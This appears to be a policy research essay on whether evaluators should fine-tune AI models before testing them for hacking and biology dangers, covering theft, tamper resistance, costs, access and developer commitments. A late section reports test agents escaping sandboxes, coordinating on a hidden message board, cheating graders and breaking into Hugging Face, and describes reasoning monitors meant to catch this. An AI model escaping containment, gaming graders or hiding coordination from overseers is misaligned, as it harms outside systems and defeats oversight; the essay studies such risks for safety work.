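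But the two experiments differ in more than their starting models. Princeton tested its agent on high-school challenges, while OpenAI used professional ones. OpenAI also allowed 12 attempts on both sides of its comparison, so extra retries could not raise its measured gain as they did Princeton's. The amount of data may matter too, since OpenAI had 264 challenges, while Li and colleagues trained on more than 160,000 worked examples and report a large gain on models released well after Qwen2.5-Coder. If their result holds up, the small training set may explain the lack of progress with gpt-oss as much as the model's earlier training does.

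None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the same hacking practice to versions of one model saved before, during and after its general training as an agent. If the gain from practice shrank from one version to the next, general training would be the likely cause. "Less to gain" is a plausible explanation for the result of one well-run experiment, but the 2026 result is a reason to doubt that it applies everywhere.

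Removing refusals raised one biology score from zero to above the expert level, no matter how well OpenAI had trained the model beforehand. So a developer who skips fine-tuning because the model is already a capable agent still needs to test a version that doesn't refuse.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured a gain on a long end-to-end run. OpenAI came closest, but its model scored 0 percent both before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't give a useful estimate of the gain. All the measured improvements are on single questions, challenges or vulnerabilities. As the earlier examples showed, a gain on short tasks can lead to a very large or very small gain on the full attack.

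The experiment is more practical now than it was in August 2025. Back then, gpt-oss never succeeded on OpenAI's ranges, so reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. Kimi K3 has since completed AISI's range in one of ten runs. If its true success rate is about 10 percent, more than 99 percent of groups of 64 attempts would include at least one success, so an evaluator could train it directly on complete attacks in similar networks and keep AISI's range for the test. General agent training may leave less for hacking practice to add on short challenges, but it also makes models capable enough that training on whole attacks can work.

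## Closed and open-weight models call for different tests

Training a model on whole attacks may now be practical, but whether an evaluator should do so for a given model depends on who else could train it. Some attackers can only send the model prompts, while someone with a copy of the weights can train it as far as their skill and budget allow.

### Who could train the model

There are four main forms of access, and each calls for different preparation by the evaluator.

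| Access | Who could train the model | Training that matches the threat | Training that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, prompts only | Only the developer | Removing refusals, then good prompting and scaffolding | Practice on the dangerous tasks |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service | Customers whose data passes the developer's checks | Fine-tuning through the same service, within its limits | Reinforcement learning with the developer's own software |
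| Closed, but a thief or insider has the weights | The thief or insider | Whatever that person's skill and budget allow | Training that only a richer actor could afford |
| Open-weight | Anyone | Everything the best-equipped attacker in the threat model could do | Training so costly that the attacker could build a similar model instead |

A customer who can only send prompts may still get past refusals, either with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 in their biology tests to estimate the most help such a customer could get. This overstates the threat a little, because jailbreaks don't always work, but it means the evaluators don't need to find the best jailbreak themselves.

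With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model without handing over the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models, cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues removed safety training from both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. It concludes that restricting open weights doesn't fix this weakness. That is correct, but a developer can screen uploaded data and close abusive accounts, and can do neither once the weights are public. Screening isn't reliable, though, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem. A realistic test of a closed model therefore uses the actual fine-tuning service and includes attempts to get disguised harmful data past its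 checks.

Someone who steals a model's weights can train it in any way, so evaluators need to know what training the thief could afford. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a ranking by RAND, an American research institute, that puts thieves in five tiers. The second tier is one security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The third includes cybercrime groups and insiders, and the fifth covers top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Insiders may be able to do more than their budget suggests, because they may already have access to the developer's training software and helpful-only models. A thief might also publish the weights, which would make the model open-weight.

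For an open-weight model, it is useful to test attacks that cost up to roughly as much as building a similar model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At $4.50 an hour, about the most that the Princeton group's attacker would have paid, that comes to $9.5 million. OpenAI's million-dollar attacker could afford a little over a tenth of that. An attacker with $10 million might not need gpt-oss at all, if they also had the data and expertise.

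### Whether to fine-tune closed models as well

Theft, insiders and fine-tuning services are reasons to fine-tune a closed model before testing it. Fine-tuning is useful even if nobody else can ever train the model, because its users will try far more prompts and scaffolds than the evaluators did, and some will get better results, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. A fine-tuned model's score probably includes some margin for these improvements.

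Developers can argue that access controls make the test excessive. They can check who their customers are, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. The people able to steal the weights may also not be the people the model would help most. Google DeepMind makes this argument in its safety framework, which Zhang quotes. Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and thinks these actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third tier.

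This is a reasonable argument about a lone novice who wants a biological weapon. It is weaker for insiders, who don't need to break in, and for network attacks, where a state could steal the model and make good use of it. It also assumes the thief keeps the weights private. If a developer offers only prompting, can show that its weights are secure, and tests a helpful-only model with a good scaffold, it has little need for task-specific fine-tuning. A developer that sells fine-tuning should at least test what the service allows.

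### Why open release makes the test necessary

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers can undo a model's safety training, delete code meant to prevent harmful uses, or optimise the model for harm. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, so the report focuses on highly motivated attackers. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and altered image generators have become the most common tools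 for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Attackers' methods and supply of training data also improve after a model's release. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that outputs from even strongly safeguarded closed models can help train open models for harmful tasks.

Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, estimated possible harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the released version and not what the model could do after further fine-tuning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, although it remains unclear how to do this rigorously.

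A developer who is still unsure after testing can release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues discuss the option of first offering fine-tuning of the closed model, with few limits on the data, so that the developer can see how people misuse it before publishing the weights. A trial without incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, because a patient attacker could wait for the weights.

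### The gpt-oss decision and marginal risk

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI examined whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance biological capabilities, because at least one existing open model scored about as well on most of its tests.

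High is an absolute standard, but the question about biology concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little if people can already download an equally capable one. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. But that could equally be a reason for a stricter absolute limit, since the developer couldn't undo a mistake.

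Marginal risk depends heavily on which models the evaluators use for comparison. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI cites their capabilities as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing earlier, it might have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

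OpenAI's two accounts also describe the comparison differently. The model card says that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues make that claim about the released gpt-oss without browsing, and they describe the fine-tuned version as generally the most capable of the open models. Their account gives weaker support for the release, because an attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model too. But gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller if OpenAI had also fine-tuned its rivals.

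Test scores don't measure everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues, for example, mention how easy the model is to fine-tune and run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with 16. A model that only matched its rivals' scores could still give more people the same ability if it was cheaper to run. Outside reviewers also suggested a calculation that would help show how far open models could do what closed models refuse to do. OpenAI declined because closed models seldom refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would be of little use for judging real malicious tasks.

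Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone, since many small advances can add up to a dangerous one. Let $S_k$ be the best score that an attacker could reach by fine-tuning the $k$-th open release. Its marginal advance is

$$\Delta_k = S_k - \max_{j<k} S_j$$

Suppose the best open model scores 30, the dangerous level is 50, and developers accept any release that raises the best score by no more than 3 points. Seven releases that each add 3 points bring the score to 51, even though every developer has followed the rule. With a safety margin of 5 points, the absolute rule from earlier, $S + m < T$, would have blocked the fifth release, because 45 + 5 is not below 50.

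But an absolute rule restrains only the developers who adopt it. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, which sometimes completes AISI's range, so a similar model from a more cautious company would add little on that test. It makes sense to require every developer to meet the absolute limit first. If rival models already exceed it, a developer could still argue that its own release adds nothing, but it should then have to fine-tune those models too, because otherwise it doesn't know what attackers can already do.

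### Tests by other developers

Few developers have published the fine-tuned scores this comparison needs. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They read the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nine of the reports don't mention any tampering tests, including those for DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, and GLM-4.5 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

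Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. They chose the models for their survey in October 2025, and none came from Moonshot, Xiaomi, Mistral or Meta. The survey therefore doesn't show what those companies have done, or what anyone has published about models released in 2026. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by April 2026, but Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had said little in public about whom they expect to misuse their models.

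The survey covers developers' own reports but not tests by governments. Researchers at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, have published fine-tuning tests, but they tested their own models, which they had trained to find out whether a developer can make retraining harder.

### Making models harder to retrain

A model is tamper-resistant if an attacker needs a lot of training to restore what the developer removed. Most attempts at this have trained the finished model further, to make it refuse requests or to suppress some of its knowledge. These methods tend to leave the ability in place, so the attacker only has to reveal it. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone standard versions of these methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights. The best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outside researchers attacked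 them.

Developers can instead filter the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material and an attacker has to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep some harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

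The filtered models did poorly on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. But the unfiltered model had only modest ability in this area to begin with, scoring about 50 percent on four-way multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25.

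The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, such as when an attacker gave the model a search tool. A defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. That attack is similar to what OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to answer biology questions with a browser.

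OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little, since the model performed about as well as o4-mini in biology. However, OpenAI removed some hazardous material but otherwise only cut several biology datasets roughly in half. A model can learn a great deal from half a dataset, so this result is weak evidence against the stricter filters in *Deep Ignorance*.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model actively worse at a subject while it was still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, that step is

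$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; D_F)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; D_F)$ is the model's loss on the medical documents, $\eta$ is the usual learning rate, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. This step increases the loss by adding the gradient, which ordinary training subtracts. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

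| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then suppression after training | Filtering, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training made the attack three times as long for the smallest model and about twenty times as long for the largest, although the suppression strength was different for the largest. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging. But even an attack of 2.09 million tokens uses only about 0.01 percent as much text as the largest model saw in its original training, and suppression also made that model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

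The figures for filtering alone look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Part of the difference probably comes from how the results were measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning the style of journal articles, but answering the questions that O'Brien and colleagues used requires particular facts.

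None of these experiments shows that a developer could stop someone from retraining a model to attack networks. Filtering works best on knowledge that belongs to a distinct field. Offensive hacking overlaps heavily with defensive security work, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit it. Hacking also requires much of the same skill as ordinary programming, which developers are unlikely to filter out.

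Tamper resistance may also be quick and cheap for an attacker to overcome. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting training data would hold attackers back. Evaluators need to train a resistant model for longer before testing it, because a score after only a few hundred steps may be low just because they stopped too soon. They also need to give the model documents or a browser, and to try other ways of altering it, such as merging it with another model or removing some of its parameters.

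## The cost of the method and the danger of the models it creates

Testing a tamper-resistant model requires longer training and more kinds of attack, which makes an already expensive method more expensive. In 2024, METR designed its example protocol so that a small team could finish an evaluation in about a month for less than $2 million. At $2 million each, ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and METR thought that much more than this might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. These figures are planning targets, not actual spending, and elsewhere in the protocol METR allows "a few million dollars".

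The targets are probably too low for the tests that matter most now. METR sorted its tasks by how long they take a person, and only one or two were in its top two levels, which begin at 16 hours. A suite built around attacks like AISI's 20-hour range would consist mostly of tasks at those levels.

### Computing, tasks and staff

Computing can be almost free or very expensive, depending on what the training is for. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models against harmful reinforcement learning, compares its own attacks on safety-trained models with building a similarly harmful model from a pretrained one. Building the model takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 270 to 1,400 times as much as the attacks. The attacks therefore took a little under two GPU-hours, or about $8 at the $4.50 an hour used earlier. But they only made a model produce harmful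 answers, and did not teach it to carry out a long task.

The newest figure for serious training comes from Wallace and colleagues, who in 2025 assumed their attacker had a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI may have spent a different amount. The cost was high enough to matter even to OpenAI, whose team said it lacked the capacity to give every comparison model the same training.

Training and test tasks need people who know the subject. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues built one new biology test, TroubleshootingBench, with questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Scientists with doctorates wrote out more than 100 protocols from their own laboratory work, and the team kept 52, with three short questions each, for a total of 156. Twelve such experts answered one question per protocol to set a human baseline. Building a simulated company network takes far more work than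 this.

Blocking the websites that held solutions to the hacking tasks took work too. The team used o3 to list the sites and repeated the search several times.

This work requires specialists in several fields. The gpt-oss paper has five authors, who thank eight colleagues for jobs such as fine-tuning, designing the cyber tests and running the evaluations. Testing a model on network attacks also requires security engineers to build the cyber ranges and contain the model. A developer may already employ such people, but they probably have other work before a release.

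### Why long tasks cost more

Under METR's protocol, a model's computing budget for a task is at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If an expert costs $100 an hour, that budget is at least $100 for a 30-minute component task and $4,000 for a 20-hour attack. The table also applies those rates to training, which METR did not do.

| | 30-minute component task | 20-hour attack |
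|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance for one attempt | $100 | $4,000 |
| One reinforcement learning group of 64 attempts | $6,400 | $256,000 |
| 100 expert demonstrations | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| 300 test runs | $30,000 | $1.2 million |

The last row assumes 300 runs because evaluators need 300 consecutive failures to put a model's success rate below 1 percent. On the long attack, those runs alone could use up more than half of METR's $2 million. The actual cost may be much lower, since many attempts end early. METR also lets evaluators cut the hardest runs short when the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. This saves money, but it relies on the evaluators' own judgement of what the model can do, which the test was supposed to check.

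Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. If an attack has $n$ independent steps, each costing $c$ to attempt, and the model passes each with probability $p$, then the average cost of one successful attempt is

$$\frac{nc}{p^n}$$

With $p = 0.9$, going from 16 steps to 32 doubles the cost of an attempt but makes each success about eleven times as expensive, or about six times if every attempt stops at its first failure. METR notes that the cost of checking whether a model has really done a task is mostly proportional to the cost of doing it, so checking becomes more expensive too. Someone also has to read the transcripts of failed runs, which are longer for longer tasks.

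### Keeping up with releases

METR chose a month because a developer could reasonably pause a release or further training for that long. If the developer's own team can't greatly improve a model in that time, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort, though the team may have missed a simple trick.

METR expected that a developer might evaluate a model each time its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, doubled. One team can just fit ten month-long evaluations into a year by doing them in sequence. If the developer keeps training during each test, the evaluations overlap and it needs more than one team. Fine-tuning makes the schedule harder, because the evaluators can't start until they have a version close to the final one, and they have to finish fine-tuning it before the main test begins.

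The results can also go out of date during the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the released one. Rival models change too, and two of gpt-oss's rivals came out too late for SecureBio to include in its tests.

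### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators may have the money and staff but no way to train the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts, including to helpful-only versions; read the model's reasoning; switch off safety filters | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
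| 2 | Fine-tune on their own data without filtering; change sampling settings; see the probabilities of output tokens | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Inspect and change internal activity; fine-tune with their own training objective | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels around the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. They believe Level 1 is the minimum the Code requires, although they acknowledge the Code is open to interpretation. If they are right, a developer could comply without letting any outsider fine-tune its model. Level 2 covers training on examples, but that may not be enough for a full test. Reinforcement learning on simulated attacks would probably need Level 3 or a special service that connects the evaluators' networks to the developer's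 training software.

Outsiders often get much less time than the Code suggests. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, so permission to fine-tune would have been of little use to AISI and Apollo. They also found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days or tried Level 3 access on a closed model.

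Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators wider access. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could misuse the model or leak the training data and the methods used to get past its safeguards. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Staff also have to spend time setting up and supervising the access. Charnock and colleagues argue that Level 2 access is nevertheless "clearly within reach", because evaluators can train a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluators do, and one employee to coordinate the work.

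These measures deal fairly well with theft of the weights, but they don't solve the staffing problem. The developer could instead do the training itself and let outsiders inspect it on site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days after a security incident. That is enough time to examine records and question the people who did the training, but not to repeat the training.

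### Cheaper substitutes

Developers can save money by fine-tuning a model once per generation and assuming that later updates would gain about as much from fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues similarly reserve deeper access for releases with a significant jump in capability. The training tasks and simulated networks are reusable, so even a second full evaluation should cost less than the first, provided the tasks are not in the new model's training data.

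The weakness of this substitute is that the developer forecasts what the model can do instead of testing it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that warning signs may appear too late, or at the same time as the dangerous ability. Better elicitation could also raise both at once. The substitute is reasonable for a minor update whose scores before fine-tuning have barely changed. It is much less reasonable when the developer has changed how it trains agents, since that could also change how much the model gains from fine-tuning.

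Training only on component tasks would cut the training costs in the table to a fortieth. Evaluators can still run the trained model on the whole attack, and this combination probably gives the most information for the money. If they also skip the full runs, they save up to another $1.2 million but have to infer the result from component scores, and earlier examples showed that this inference can be badly wrong in either direction.

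A third option, which METR's procedure allows, is to count easily fixed failures as successes without fixing them. This requires only reading the transcripts. It works well for a malformed command, but it can't show what a model would do after learning a skill it lacks, so it is a poor substitute for fine-tuning when attackers can train the model themselves.

Adding a safety margin to the model's score before fine-tuning requires the least work from evaluators, but a margin wide enough to cover unknown gains from training may force the developer to restrict a harmless model. METR accepts some of this burden on developers. It describes its protocol as a conservative early warning, and says that a developer whose model exceeds the protocol's threshold will often do better to pause and build more thorough tests than to adopt expensive protections immediately.

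METR would like cheap approximations to screen models, so that developers need the full evaluation only when the stakes are highest. Its protocol already includes a rough screen, which combines a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths into a single score in hours. A model that completed every task of up to an hour and nothing longer would score about one hour, and METR considers a catastrophe unlikely if the score is below that. Developers can use this screen to skip further testing of weak models, but probably not of the leading ones, since Claude Mythos Preview has finished a 20-hour attack.

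A developer can also skip fine-tuning if screening shows that a helpful-only model already crosses the dangerous level, since the developer then knows the model needs safeguards. Fine-tuning is worth its cost mainly for models that fall between these two cases, and for models whose weights the developer is about to publish.

### A more capable and less restrained model

Evaluators who do the training properly end up with a model that is better at the dangerous task than the released one and doesn't refuse to do it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that merely having a powerful model can put the public at risk. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during fine-tuning. METR was writing about powerful models in general, but training a copy to attack networks makes all of these risks worse.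 For example, a thief would benefit from the evaluators' training without having to do it.

The danger also lasts as long as the weights exist. A developer can stop misuse of a public service by shutting it down, but someone could still steal the finished model after training ends.

Attackers might also steal the recipe, meaning the training tasks, grading programs and settings. More people may handle the recipe than the weights, and an attacker could use it to train any suitable open-weight model. A stolen recipe is therefore more dangerous if it improves several models than if it works only on a single closed model.

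The more hidden dangerous ability the training brings out, the more the test reveals, and the more a thief would gain by stealing the trained model. OpenAI's training on hacking tasks barely improved gpt-oss, so the trained copy was only slightly more useful to a hacker than the version OpenAI published.

Training can weaken a model's restraint even when nobody is trying to remove it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes this as a known effect of fine-tuning that can happen with entirely harmless data. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained five models on harmless demonstrations of writing code, and trained three of those models on harmless demonstrations of using websites as well. They tested the models on ordinary tasks and on harmful ones, such as illegally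 sharing files. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

| Model and training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
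| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

After training, the models completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons and refused fewer in six. The exceptions were GLM and Qwen on the web tasks. If there were 63 harmful web tasks, as the percentages suggest, GLM's refusals rose only from two to three and Qwen's from two to eight.

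Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a loss of safety, but much of it seems to come from greater ability. If $r$ is the share of harmful tasks a model refuses and $q$ is its success rate on the rest, the share it completes is

$$C = (1 - r)\,q$$

On the web tasks, Llama's $q$ rose from 35 to 67 percent. If only its refusals had changed, it would have completed about 32 percent of the harmful tasks after training, not 62. By this estimate, which assumes that the tasks Llama stopped refusing were as hard as the others, fewer refusals account for about 8 points of the 38-point gain. Fewer refusals can't explain Qwen's gain, because it refused more web tasks after training and still completed four times as many.

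The exact figures call for some caution. The paper's main table shows no improvement for Llama on ordinary code tasks, but another table lists the trained agent at 84 percent. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also criticise earlier fine-tuning studies for using limited and seemingly arbitrary settings. They argue that researchers should train towards a specific capability goal and measure safety against it. Hahm and colleagues had no such goal, so with different settings their models might have reached the same ability with a smaller or larger loss of restraint.

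Hahm and colleagues also tried to restore refusals by adding text to the start of the model's response. Beginning every response with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but cut its success on ordinary ones from 22 to 10 percent. When they used a language model to search for better openings, refusals rose by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code, while ordinary performance fell by only about 2. This could help a developer who wants to use a trained agent for other work, but it would not protect anyone if the model were stolen, because the thief could leave out the added text.

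All these tests measure whether a model obeys a harmful instruction. An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found flaws in a shared service that the sandboxes used to install software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network.

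About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) post about the investigation. They communicated through a message board they had improvised inside the shared service, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

OpenAI does not attribute the incident to task-specific fine-tuning. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. During a reinforcement learning run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat. The training rewarded some of this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have encouraged similar behaviour in the tests. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in public products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

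Evaluators who fine-tune models have reason to worry about the same conditions. They also turn safeguards off, and they may use reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, where an agent that breaks into the grading system can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable model is hard to contain during a cyber test, but it doesn't show how much harder fine-tuning would make it.

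Persistence is a particular problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may have had no solution. Most of the agents had found their hidden answers by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader also checked how they had found them. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the attack on Hugging Face earned them nothing.

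When OpenAI tested gpt-oss a year earlier, one of the model's faults was giving up too soon. Training that fault away may give evaluators a better estimate of what an attacker could do, but it may also make the agent more likely to look for a way out of the test when it gets stuck.

### Safeguards for trained test models

The first safeguard is better isolation. OpenAI says it is building sandboxes that share less with one another, and adding barriers so that a single failure doesn't give a model access to the internet. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Such monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe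 alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. The failure was also partly human, since an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

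OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. In a later test, its standard ChatGPT software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than 100-fold. Evaluators could use similar protections but would need to check that a model told to stay within bounds still does its best on the permitted task.

Stand-in tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills, make what the model learns less dangerous. Most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss were stand-ins. They are harder to arrange for hacking, because the skills a model learns by breaking into a simulated network also work on real ones. Stand-ins mainly keep real targets and secrets out of the training data.

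Deleting the trained weights after the test would remove the risk that METR attributes to possessing them. OpenAI quarantined its research model's weights after the July incident, which preserved them for study but left them open to theft. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent evaluators need lasting access to a model to replicate results, which deletion would prevent. A developer could keep the weights under strict controls until an outside reviewer has finished, then delete them. The training recipe would still exist, and anyone who had it and the original model could repeat the training.

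Publishing few details makes the training method harder to copy. Wallace and colleagues did not release their trained models and described the training only in general terms. They judged that the benefits of this openness outweighed the help it might give attackers. Withholding details also makes the work harder to check, though an outside reviewer with access to them could confirm that the training was competent without publishing them.

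Containment adds to the cost of the method. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal testing grow as models improve. METR set its $2 million target two years before the incident, so a current budget would probably need more for containment.

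Choosing not to train such models before an open-weight release would be a mistake, even if it seems safer, because it would leave attackers to discover what the model can do. The evaluators' copy adds little danger in this case, since other people could make their own soon afterward.

The argument is weaker for a closed model with secure weights. The trained copy may be more dangerous than anything an attacker could otherwise obtain, so the test itself creates the hazard. The developer may still need the result, since someone could someday steal the weights and do the same training, but it can delay the test until its isolation and monitoring are good enough. A developer that can't contain the trained copy can instead assume that the model would reach the dangerous level after training, and protect the model accordingly.

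## What developers have promised and what they report doing

Training a dangerous copy of a model takes money, specialists and secure computers, and for a closed model usually only the developer can decide to do it. To find out whether a developer does this, outsiders rely on its public safety framework, where it sets out what it intends to do for all its models, and its public reports on particular models, where it describes what it did. OpenAI's frameworks are the most informative about fine-tuning, because OpenAI once promised to do it for every danger it tracked and later narrowed the promise.

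### OpenAI's promise of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains the broadest commitment. OpenAI planned to score each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It wanted the score without safeguards to reflect the "worst known case", so it would test both base models with good prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". The commitment covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

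Fine-tuning was one of OpenAI's reasons for scoring the categories separately. A model trained to hack might become much more dangerous in that category alone, and OpenAI wanted a rise in any one category to trigger its rules.

OpenAI also had to strengthen its security against theft of the weights if a model without safeguards scored "high" in any category, or was forecast to. If fine-tuning showed that a thief could train the model to that level, OpenAI would have had to strengthen security whether or not it planned to publish the weights.

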